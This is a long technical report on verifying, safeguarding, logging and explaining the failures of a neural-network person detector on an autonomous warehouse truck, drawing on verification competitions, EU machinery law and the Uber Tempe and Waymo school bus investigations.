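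Verification tools have improved considerably since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of under two minutes per task, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of these was a task the 2017 tool had failed to solve.

The competition's main track has also grown, from 16 benchmarks, or sets of tasks, in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. The largest network in 2026, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%.

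### Proofs about camera images

The size of the truck's network therefore no longer rules out a proof, but stating what to prove is a bigger difficulty. An engineer can write "another aircraft is directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles, because those are the inputs of an ACAS Xu network. The truck's network receives brightness and colour values, and nobody has a formula that separates all images with a person from all images without one. If someone had such a formula, the truck could use it instead of the network. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), current challenges include the size of networks and the limited range of properties that people can express.

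Researchers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the answer. In one competition task, the question was whether a simplified object detector would still find the same object after any such change. A proof of this kind would cover one picture of a worker and versions of it with slightly different pixels, but not a picture of the same worker in a yellow rain jacket.

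These proofs cover very small changes. In a benchmark for indoor robots, networks had to recognise an object while the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 tasks and found possible errors in six of them. The truck moves 20 centimetres between images, which is 20,000 times as far.

Asking for larger changes has a cost. Ladner and colleagues list networks that developers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier, using small photographs in ten categories. The competition's winning tool tried to verify them:

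| Largest change to any pixel, as a share of its full range | Images classified correctly | Images with a proof of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 (0.8%) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 (3.1%) | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A person detector with 57% accuracy would be useless on a truck, however strong its proofs. The percentages come from general photographs in ten categories, so they do not carry over to detecting people, but low sun changes pixels by far more than 3%.

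A manufacturer could work around the missing formula by putting a second network in front of the first. This generator produces an image from a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. The manufacturer could then state a property about distance instead of pixels. In the 2026 competition, the best tools solved 20 of 21 tasks that combined a generator with a network that estimates distance, and 12 of those 20 properties were false. However, such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may not cover a worker crouching against low sun.

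### Proofs about a machine in motion

A proof about single images would still not show that the truck avoids a collision, because each output affects what the camera records next. For controllers with few inputs, verifiers can account for this feedback. They begin with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculate bounds on the network's output for the whole set, and work out every position and speed the machine could have one control step later. These results become the starting set for the next step. The bounds widen over successive steps, and the set may eventually become too large to prove anything.

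In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 tasks of this kind. In the task most similar to the truck's, a small network controls the speed of a car that is roughly 80 to 100 metres behind another when the car in front brakes. All four tools proved that the gap stays large enough for the next five seconds, each in four seconds of computing or less.

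These controllers are much smaller than the networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. None had more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers, and the results had hardly changed since 2025. A spacecraft docking task remained unsolved for another year, although simulations of it looked safe. One tool completed a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Better methods are appearing. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a tool that solved more of the 2025 tasks than the best earlier method that calculates in discrete time steps.

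How developers train a controller also affects how long it takes to verify. In one task, two networks steered a robot around an obstacle, and the developers had trained one of them to cope with uncertain measurements. The tool CORA verified that network in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds. A manufacturer that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

The truck's manufacturer could use these methods if it divided the work between two networks. A large one would estimate the distance to the nearest person from the camera image, and a small one would set the speed from that distance, the current speed and the load. A verifier could then prove that the small network always commands a stop when the estimated distance is 2 metres or less. According to TR 5469, dividing a network into modules can help make verification feasible. But if the large network detects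 no one in the aisle, the small one will correctly drive on, so the proof would not have protected the crouching worker.

### Differences between the verified model and the machine

A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the machine may differ from it. Sasaki and colleagues describe an aircraft system in which networks advise the pilot to climb or descend. With the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the system was safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but unsafe if the pilot always chose the worst one. Similarly, a proof that assumes the truck brakes on a dry floor no longer holds on a wet one.

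The way a tool models the controller's timing can also reverse a result. Three of the tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required position in time. The fourth found a violation because it modelled the controller as reacting continuously, while the others modelled it as updating its output every 0.05 seconds.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. In the small network, any shape at height 0.5 with a contrast of at least 0.76 gets an exact score of at least 0.52, so the truck stops. If the truck's computer stores contrast only in steps of 0.05, it rounds 0.76 to 0.75, the score becomes 0.5, and the truck keeps going. Real rounding errors are usually far smaller, but they can add up over a network's millions of operations, and even a small error can change the decision when an input lies very close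 to the threshold.

Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their tool used rounded arithmetic and could not guarantee its results. The organisers of the 2026 competition created a separate category for counterexamples that relied on a tolerance of up to 0.0001. The organisers concede that results in borderline cases can still change with how a computer runs the network. The truck's manufacturer can require a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding. It also has to verify the version it installs. Developers often compress a network to fit a small computer, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, and a proof about the original does not cover the compressed copy.

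The verifier may contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, gave no such answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce proofs, which would let a separate program check their answers.

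### Backup functions, limiters and voting

No proof can yet cover "a person is present", so the manufacturer needs other protection in case the AI misses someone. TR 5469 recommends an architecture that tolerates failures, rather than relying only on improvements to the AI. It describes three such architectures, which a manufacturer can use separately or together.

One safeguard is a backup function with switching. A monitor checks the network while the truck is running and, if it detects a problem, hands control to a simpler conventional function or cuts the power. The monitor may check whether the image resembles the training data, whether the output is plausible, or whether values inside the network are unusual. For example, it could measure glare and, above a certain level, slow the truck to a crawl and leave detection to the laser scanner.

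The monitor has to detect problems that the network's developers cannot describe. TR 5469 says that simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the input has many dimensions. The network's confidence is also unreliable, because classifiers often "fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". The switch also has to happen early enough for the truck to stop. At 2 metres per second, the truck needs 1.5 metres to stop, so an alarm raised when the worker is 1 metre ahead comes too late.

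**A limiter on the allowed actions.** A conventional function calculates which actions are safe, and the network can choose only among those. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. For a moving machine, a fixed limit is seldom suitable, because the safe speed depends on the situation. If the truck's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, the limiter can calculate the highest safe speed from the free distance *d* that the scanner measures ahead:

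highest safe speed = √(*d* / 0.375)

With 6 metres free, the speed limit is 4 metres per second, which is faster than the truck travels. With 1.5 metres free, it is 2 metres per second, and with half a metre it is about 1.2. If the truck is at the limit and brakes fully, its speed falls at the same rate as the limit, so it stops just before the obstacle. Control engineers call the set of states within the limit invariant, because a machine that starts inside it can always stay inside. The network could command full speed at every moment and the truck would still stop for a stationary obstacle, provided the scanner and brakes worked.

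**Redundant networks with voting** process the same scene, and the truck follows their combined answer. Suppose each of three networks misses 1 person in 100 and raises a false alarm in 1 empty scene in 100, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping | People missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One network alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| At least two of three detect a person | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
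| Any of three detects a person | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 100 |

But as with the freight train's six channels, no voting rule can detect a person whom all the networks miss. TR 5469 suggests diversifying the networks through different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Changing only the random seed is not enough, since the retrained networks described earlier still shared some errors.

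### Conditions that defeat the network and the safeguard together

Safeguards are attractive because they multiply small numbers. Suppose errors by the network lead to a hazardous approach to a person 0.01 times an hour, and the laser scanner then fails to stop the truck on 1 demand in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour

That is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, on the border between PL a and PL b. Now suppose that 5% of the network's errors occur in conditions, such as thick dust, that also blind the scanner. In those cases the scanner gives no protection:

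0.01 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0005 per hour

The truck now fails dangerously about once in 2,000 hours, or twice a year, which is too often even for PL a. A better scanner would hardly help, because the failures that the two share make up most of the total.

| Share of network errors that coincide with a blind scanner | Average time between dangerous failures (scanner fails on 1 demand in 1,000) | The same with a scanner that fails on 1 in 10,000 |
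|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| 0.1% | 50,000 hours | 91,000 hours |
| 1% | 9,100 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 5% | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

The whole stop function can reach PL d only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the network's errors coincide with a blind scanner, even if the scanner never fails otherwise. To show this by counting, the manufacturer would have to observe about 30,000 network errors without the scanner being blind during any of them. At 0.01 errors an hour, that takes 3.0 million hours, as long as testing the complete stop function directly. A safeguard therefore reduces the testing needed only if the manufacturer has another reason to believe that the failures are independent.

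If engineers knew that the network failed in low sun and dust, they could test the scanner in those conditions. Without an explanation of the network's errors, they have no list of the conditions that cause them, so they cannot show that the scanner works in all of those conditions.

They can, however, start with the scanner, whose weaknesses they understand much better. Suppose the truck spends 1% of its time in thick dust, where the network makes 0.05 errors an hour. The shared failures come to 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005 per hour, as before, but now the engineers can measure both factors. They can also make the truck stop whenever the scanner detects dust, without having to explain any of the network's errors. If this safeguard works 99% of the time, the shared failures drop to 0.000005 per hour, and the truck fails dangerously about once in 69,000 hours.

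This argument needs a safeguard whose failure conditions engineers can list, which favours simple equipment. It is much weaker for two networks that check each other, since neither has such a list. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure, but a simulation contains only the conditions its developers thought to include.

A safeguard without machine learning can still share a weakness with the network. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe conventional software that combines images from three optical sensors into a three-dimensional view of a danger zone and stops the machine if any object enters. Engineers can assess this software with proven methods. But if the truck used cameras for such a system, sun through the loading door might dazzle them along with the network's camera, so a laser scanner or radar could be a better choice.

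### The cost of tight limits

A manufacturer that responds to this uncertainty with very strict safeguards may lose the benefit of using a neural network. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the output can restrict a network so much that the system just behaves like the limiter.

Suppose the truck takes 30 seconds to drive along a 60-metre aisle at 2 metres per second. The manufacturer adds a limiter that cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second whenever the scanner detects anything within 3 metres in any direction. Pallets line the aisle, so the limit always applies and the trip takes two minutes. The truck would be just as fast without its camera network. The factory might then need four times as many trucks in the same aisles, or go back to forklifts with drivers, and either choice brings its own risks.

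The limiter based on free distance is less restrictive, because it ignores pallets at the side. But it also ignores a worker standing between them, who could step out 1 metre in front of a truck that needs 1.5 metres to stop. A camera network might detect that worker early enough to slow the truck. If the manufacturer relies on that detection to justify the speed, safety again depends on the network, whose failure rate is hard to estimate.

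This is hard to avoid when the network is meant to let a truck drive faster near people. Networks meant for other tasks, such as choosing routes or handling pallets gently, can remain useful within strict limits.

Some limits barely slow the work. The scanner has to be partly switched off when the truck drives up to a pallet, which was the main reason for using a camera network. The manufacturer could cap the speed at 0.3 metres per second for the last 2 metres, where the truck can stop within about 4 centimetres. Each approach would take almost 7 seconds instead of 1, adding less than ten minutes a day for 100 pallets. If the network missed someone in those last 2 metres, the truck could still crush a foot or pin the person against the pallet, but the person would have more time to move away and the impact would be far less violent than at full speed.

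## Recording and reconstructing an incident

If a truck hits someone despite all these measures, investigators can work only with what the truck recorded. The manufacturer has to decide what the truck will record while designing it, before knowing what investigators will need.

### What the truck should record

A useful record lets an investigator follow the stop function from the camera to the brakes and find the stage that failed.

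| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The image exactly as the network received it | Whether the worker was visible and the camera was working |
| The versions of the network and the program around it, and settings such as the threshold | Which network to run again |
| The score and any other intermediate outputs | Whether the network missed the worker or later software ignored a detection |
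| The time of each step | Whether a correct command came too late |
| The brake command and the measured speed | Whether the brakes responded |
| Distances from a laser scanner, even one that plays no part in stopping | Where the worker really was |

Timing is easy to overlook, but a truck could hit someone even if every score is right. If an overloaded computer processes each image 0.4 seconds late, a truck travelling at 2 metres per second is 80 centimetres closer to the worker than the image shows.

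The image has to be an exact copy because ordinary video compression discards details that people don't notice but networks can react to. An investigator who re-ran the network on a compressed image might get a score of 0.53 where the truck had computed 0.48, and wrongly conclude that the network had detected the worker.

Exact copies of the images take up a lot of space. At one megabyte per image and ten images a second, a truck that works 4,000 hours a year produces 144 terabytes of them. A log of only the scores, times, versions and commands, at 100 bytes per image, comes to about 14 gigabytes. The manufacturer could keep that log permanently and hold the images in a buffer that the truck overwrites every minute unless an event triggers a save.

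The network can't trigger the save, because it produces no detection when it misses someone. A collision sensor or the emergency stop button could trigger one after an accident, but not when a worker jumps clear. A scanner could trigger a save whenever something moves within 2 metres of the truck while the network's score stays low. That would also save some images of swinging doors, but it would record some of the near misses that otherwise look like uneventful trips.

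Road-vehicle investigators ask for much the same things. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, asked the driverless-taxi company Waymo about cars that had passed stopped school buses. For each incident, Waymo had to identify the version of the driving system precisely enough to reflect every software and hardware update. It also had to provide video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until at least 30 seconds after it, shown alongside the car's planned paths, its predictions of where other road users would go, and everyone's speed.

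NHTSA also asked for a brief explanation of each decision that led to a violation. If the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from the video, Waymo had to add intermediate outputs showing whatever else in the system had influenced the decision.

### The recording duties in the Machinery Regulation

European law requires less than this. In section 1.2.1 of Annex III, the European Union sets two recording duties, which cover different machines.

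| | Software log | Decision data |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | All machines with a control system | Machines whose behaviour or logic is "fully or partially self-evolving" and whose degree of autonomy can vary |
| Contents | Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data on interventions | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems |
| Period | Five years after the upload | One year after collection |
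| Purpose | To show conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request | The same |

The truck's manufacturer therefore has to keep decision data only if a frozen network counts as "self-evolving", which is still disputed. If it does not count, the manufacturer only has to keep the software log. After an incident, an authority could then find out which version the truck was running, but it might have no record of the network's output.

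Even where the duty applies, the regulation does not specify what data on decisions must include. A list of scores might be enough to comply, but without the images an investigator could not rerun the network. The one-year period is also short for rare conditions. If the sun shines through the loading door at a dangerous angle on a few mornings each March, a year of data covers those mornings only once.

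The five years run from the upload, so the duty to log a version can end while trucks are still using it. A separate requirement partly makes up for this: the machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at all times and must collect evidence of any modification. But a version number is useless if the manufacturer no longer has that version's parameters. The manufacturer should archive every network it releases and log its digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from all the parameters and changes if any of them does.

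Both sets of data exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine. Neither duty gives an injured worker, a safety representative or the factory a right to see the data. Ståhl and Romani wanted a record that the forklift driver or a safety representative could use to trace the fault, but a manufacturer could comply without providing one. It is also unclear whether "exclusively" prevents the manufacturer from using the data in its own investigation. It would be safer to agree a separate incident record with each customer, though data protection law also applies to images of workers.

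The Commission's delegated act may extend these duties by August 2028, so a truck designed with spare storage would be easier to adapt.

### Why a replay may not reproduce the event

An investigator who has the images and the archived network can rerun the computation, but on real equipment even a frozen network can give a different result the second time.

One reason is rounding. Chips that run neural networks add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 0.5, 0.0004 and 0.0004. If it starts with 0.5, it rounds 0.5004 to 0.5 after each addition, and the total is 0.5. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0008, and the total of 0.5008 rounds to 0.501. If the truck stops only when the score exceeds 0.5, it stops in the second case but not in the first. Real computers keep more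 digits, so this matters only for scores very close to the threshold. A laboratory computer with a different chip or software library can add further small differences.

The software's output may also depend on earlier images. If it averages the last five scores to suppress false alarms, a replay that begins one image before the collision lacks the earlier scores and may give a different result. If the truck's computer was so busy that it skipped every third image, a replay that processes every image does not reproduce how the software ran on the truck.

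The manufacturer can check for these problems before sale by recording ordinary trips, replaying them and comparing the scores. If replayed scores never differ from the recorded ones by more than 0.001, an investigator can rely on a replayed score of 0.2 but not on one of 0.4995. The check only works if the truck logs its original scores, even though they could in theory be recalculated from the images.

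A perfect replay shows only what happened. If the network had detected the crouching worker in the fifth image, the later images would have come from a braking truck. In a straight aisle, the recording can largely substitute for those missing images. The truck was 5.2 metres from the worker at the fifth image and would have stopped 3.7 metres away. It actually drove through that stretch and took seven images between the two points. If the worker kept still, those seven images show roughly what the camera would have recorded during braking, apart from the slight downward tilt that braking would have caused.

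That substitute does not work if the worker would have reacted to the braking, or if the truck could have steered around him. In either case, the camera would have recorded scenes that nobody has images of, so the investigator needs a simulator.

### Searching for the circumstances behind a crash

In a simulator, an investigator can remove things from the scene and see whether the crash still happens. The usual test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it, and each of the 23 missed images was a cause by that test. The test can also fail in the opposite way, by excluding real causes. If two people each drop a lit match in a forest and either match is enough to burn it down, neither match passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it. The theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular past events, extends the test to cover such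 cases.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), from King's College London and Rice University, applies this theory to a simulated car. The car drives in an open-source simulator on a track with round obstacles, and a neural network controls its steering and acceleration using a laser scan of the track around it. A search program generated layouts on which the car crashed. The study used 32 of these crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles, all on a track of the same shape.

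To explain a crash, the method removes some of the obstacles, runs the car again and checks whether the same crash happens. The explanation is the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the crash.

An obstacle that the car never observed cannot have contributed to the crash, so the group excluded such obstacles from explanations. They still have to stay on the track during the search, because once an earlier obstacle is removed, the car may get further and hit one that it never reached in the original run.

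The investigator also has to define what counts as the same crash. In one of the group's examples, the car still crashes after the second obstacle is removed, but somewhere else. If any crash counted, the method would accept the remaining obstacles as an explanation for the original crash, which they did not produce. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, because removing almost anything changes the path slightly, so almost no smaller set of obstacles would qualify. The group therefore treats two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle.

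The simplest search tries every combination of the observed obstacles. Each additional obstacle doubles the number of runs, so six obstacles require 64 runs and ten require 1,024.

The group's faster search first estimates how much each obstacle matters. It removes random groups of obstacles and notes which removals change the outcome. If removing one obstacle is enough, that obstacle gets a "responsibility" of 1. If two have to go together, each gets 1/2, and so on. The search then puts the obstacles back in order of responsibility until the original crash returns. The set it has at that point is usually too large, so an optional last step tries every combination within it to find the smallest. These are the group's median results when the search began with 200 random removals:

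| Obstacles on the track | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search with last step | Runs, guided search without it | Size of smallest set | Size of set without last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 | 3 | 7.5 |

With the last step included, the guided search found a set of the smallest possible size for all 32 crashes. It needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search at 15 obstacles, but more runs at 6 and 9 obstacles. With only 100 random removals, the ranking was less accurate, and the guided search took 1,261 runs at 15 obstacles, slightly more than the exhaustive search.

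The exhaustive search was manageable with 15 obstacles only because the cars had not observed them all. The number of runs doubles with each observed obstacle. The median of 1,152 runs is the average of 256 and 2,048, so the two middle crashes involved 8 and 11 observed obstacles. If the cars had observed all 15, each search would have taken 32,768 runs. At ten seconds per run, 399 runs take a little over an hour, while an exhaustive search through 20 observed obstacles would take about four months.

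The reduced scene may be the most useful result for a truck manufacturer. A crash that needs three obstacles instead of 15 is much easier to stage and vary with a dummy and a few pallets. Elimelech and colleagues likewise suggest using explanations to generate new examples of rare failures.

The method does not identify what would have prevented the crash. Suppose either of two pallets is enough to make the truck hit a worker. The method returns one of them as a sufficient explanation. If the factory moves only that pallet, the other can still cause a crash. Elimelech and colleagues also plan to look for necessary sets, whose removal eliminates the failure, and think these may be better suited to explaining failures.

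The choice of what to remove also limits what the method can find. The group removes only local elements, such as obstacles, and keeps fixed the parameters that affect the whole scene, such as the shape of the track. Low sun would probably count as a parameter, since it changes the entire image. An investigator who applied the method unchanged to the crouching worker could learn that one pallet and the worker were enough for the collision, but the glare would never appear in the result. Including the glare would require a neutral value to replace it with. For an obstacle, that value is its absence, but it is less obvious for sunlight or the colour of a jacket.

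The group also assumed that only the scene varies between runs, so one run per combination was enough. If the truck's crash recurred in only seven of ten replays, the investigator would have to run each combination many times and compare crash probabilities. The simulated crashes were also repeatable from the start, whereas the truck's manufacturer would first have to reproduce a real accident in its simulator.

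Even a perfect result would reveal nothing about the inside of the network, because the method treats the controller as a black box. It can show that three obstacles are enough to make the car crash, but not why the network steers into one of them, or whether it would do so if they were 10 centimetres further apart.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Investigators can often explain much of an accident without looking inside the network. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat.

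The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, had the car's recorded data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times (Fortune, 2019, reporting the NTSB's findings). WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to brake safely.

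At 45 miles per hour, the car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and 24 metres in 1.2. Hard braking on a dry road stops a car from that speed in roughly 29 metres. The system therefore had ample time to stop the car when it first detected an object, but too little by the time it identified the danger.

The NTSB found several reasons in the design around the classifier. The system had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding the collision would have taken more than the braking system's specifications allowed. The design ruled out emergency braking only to reduce the impact and left that braking to the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

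The operator was looking down at her phone. The NTSB determined that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause, and that she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force if she had been paying attention. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

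The NTSB gave a system-level explanation, which identifies the rules, equipment and decisions that let a wrong output cause harm. A network-level explanation would give the reason for the wrong output itself, but the NTSB did not explain why the classifier classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, or why its classification kept changing.

The system-level explanation was enough to make the test cars safer. Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking available again while its own system was driving, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk. The extra braking could help whatever caused the next misclassification.

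However, the Tempe system was a prototype still in development. The NTSB reasoned that such a system can be expected to fail, so the risk depends on the other layers of protection, which here included a person who was supposed to be watching. The camera-stop truck goes on sale without such a person, so its manufacturer has to claim that the network itself rarely fails. The Tempe findings would not help the manufacturer estimate the failure rate.

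### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In a more recent case, an explanation that seemed complete left some failures unexplained. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month with the document *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

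Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its driving software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the problem until a new software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

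This is a good system-level explanation because it identifies an interaction between an old rule and a new prediction method, gives the date the interaction began and leads directly to a repair. In the corrected software, staying put for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The notice does not explain why the new method led the software to determine that cars were in the way, or state whether a neural network makes those predictions.

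A week after the last update, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). More incidents followed in January, and investigators know the sequence of events in detail for one of them.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car with nobody in it that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

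The failure looked the same as in the autumn, but the recall notice does not explain it. The car stopped correctly, then moved off after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. Replaying the software alone could not reproduce this, because the answer came from outside the car. The preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant said no, or why the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

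On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is confidential and quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

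The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the corrected software has run for far longer. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the repair and 15 in the ten months after it, the monthly rate would have dropped by 70%. NHTSA can only judge whether the repair worked if it knows how often the cars encountered stopped buses, and it asked Waymo for that number in December 2025.

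The later incidents show that Waymo's explanation, even if correct, did not cover every way its cars could pass a school bus. Elimelech and colleagues had to separate crashes by type before they could explain any of them, and an investigator of real incidents must do the same with much less information. If two trucks each fail to stop for a worker, the causes may be unrelated, and a repair that prevents one failure may not prevent the other.

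### What the record can explain about the truck

For the crouching worker, a good record would take the investigator about as far as the investigation got in Tempe. If it showed a sharp image, a score near 0.2 in all 23 images, no delay and no brake command, the investigator could rule out faults in the camera, the computer's timing and the brakes. The investigator would also find that only the network could have stopped the truck, that the truck was travelling at full speed towards an open loading door, and that nobody had assessed how the door affected the light.

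The manufacturer can hang a curtain in the doorway, lower the speed there or add a scanner, and each measure would help whether the glare, the jacket or the crouch caused the miss. But because it doesn't know which of them did, it can't tell a factory that has no loading doors whether its workers are at risk.

The manufacturer could learn somewhat more if it had designed the truck's network to produce interpretable outputs between the image and the braking decision. NHTSA could ask Waymo for predicted trajectories and planned paths because the cars calculate them. The truck's network turns a million pixel values into a single score. If it also output each object's position, type and direction of travel, the log might show that it had detected something beside the pallet and labelled it as a sack. That would mean the glare had not hidden the worker completely. It would not explain why the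 network labelled him as a sack, which is the kind of question that attribution and other post-hoc methods are meant to answer.

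## Testing explanations of the network's decision

Suppose the truck's recorder worked, and the manufacturer has 23 sharp images of the crouching worker, each with a score near 0.2. The many methods for explaining such a score are all post-hoc, meaning a separate calculation produces the explanation after the network has produced its output. Each method measures something much narrower than the reason the truck kept going, and some popular ones depend very little on the network. An investigator needs to know what a method calculates and how to check the result.

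### Gradient heat maps

A gradient heat map colours each pixel according to how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image and *S* is the network's score, so the result is one slope for each number in the image. For the earlier two-input network, the slopes are 2 for contrast and 0 for height.

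Suppose the map for the crouching worker is brightest along the edge of his yellow jacket. The investigator can conclude that small changes to those pixels would affect the score more than small changes elsewhere. This doesn't show that the jacket caused the miss, because swapping a yellow jacket for a blue one is a large change, and the map only covers small ones.

The heat map can also be dark over something that mattered a great deal. For example, a unit that helps the network detect people might output max(0, 1 − 3*g*), where *g* is the strength of the glare. Without glare, the unit outputs 1. At a glare of 0.6, it outputs zero. Small changes in the glare don't alter that output, so the slope is zero and the heat map doesn't show that the glare has switched the unit off.

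Several methods modify the gradient to get around this problem or to produce clearer pictures. Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients start from a neutral image, often a black one, fade step by step to the real image, and add up the slopes along the way. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network, discarding negative values. GradCAM calculates slopes for a late layer instead of for the pixels, so its maps consist of coarse patches.

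### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. For a network, they divide the difference in score between the actual image and a comparison image among the inputs. The investigator chooses the comparison image, switches the inputs one at a time from their values in that image to their actual values, and records how much each switch changes the score. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages each input's change over all possible orders.

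In the two-input network, the missed person had a contrast of 0.6 and a height of 0.5, which gave a score of 0.2. For comparison, a person the network detected had a contrast of 0.9 and a height of 0.1, which gave a score of 0.8.

| Order of switching | Change from contrast | Change from height |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast first | −0.3 (0.8 to 0.5) | −0.3 (0.5 to 0.2) |
| Height first | −0.6 (0.8 to 0.2) | 0 (0.8 to 0.8) |
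| Average, the Shapley value | −0.45 | −0.15 |

The two values add up to −0.6, the difference between the scores. Contrast seems to account for three quarters of the miss.

If the comparison is instead a blank image, with both inputs and the score at zero, the same calculation gives +0.4 for contrast and −0.2 for height. Contrast now counts in favour of a detection, and only height counts against it. Both results are correct, because each describes how the missed person differs from a different comparison. A Shapley value is therefore of little use unless the investigator names the comparison.

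Two inputs have only four combinations to run, but an image divided into 20 regions has about a million, and a method that treated every pixel separately could never finish. Programs therefore switch whole groups of pixels together and estimate the average from a sample of combinations, which adds some random error.

### Groups of similar failures

A heat map or a set of Shapley values applies to only one image. To find out whether a miss is part of a pattern, engineers can sort many failures into groups and look for what the failures in each group have in common.

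*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) groups a network's failures using heat maps of its internal layers. For each failure, the method passes the output back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. It then measures the distance between the maps of every two failures and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer that yields the most compact groups. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and tries to identify the cause.

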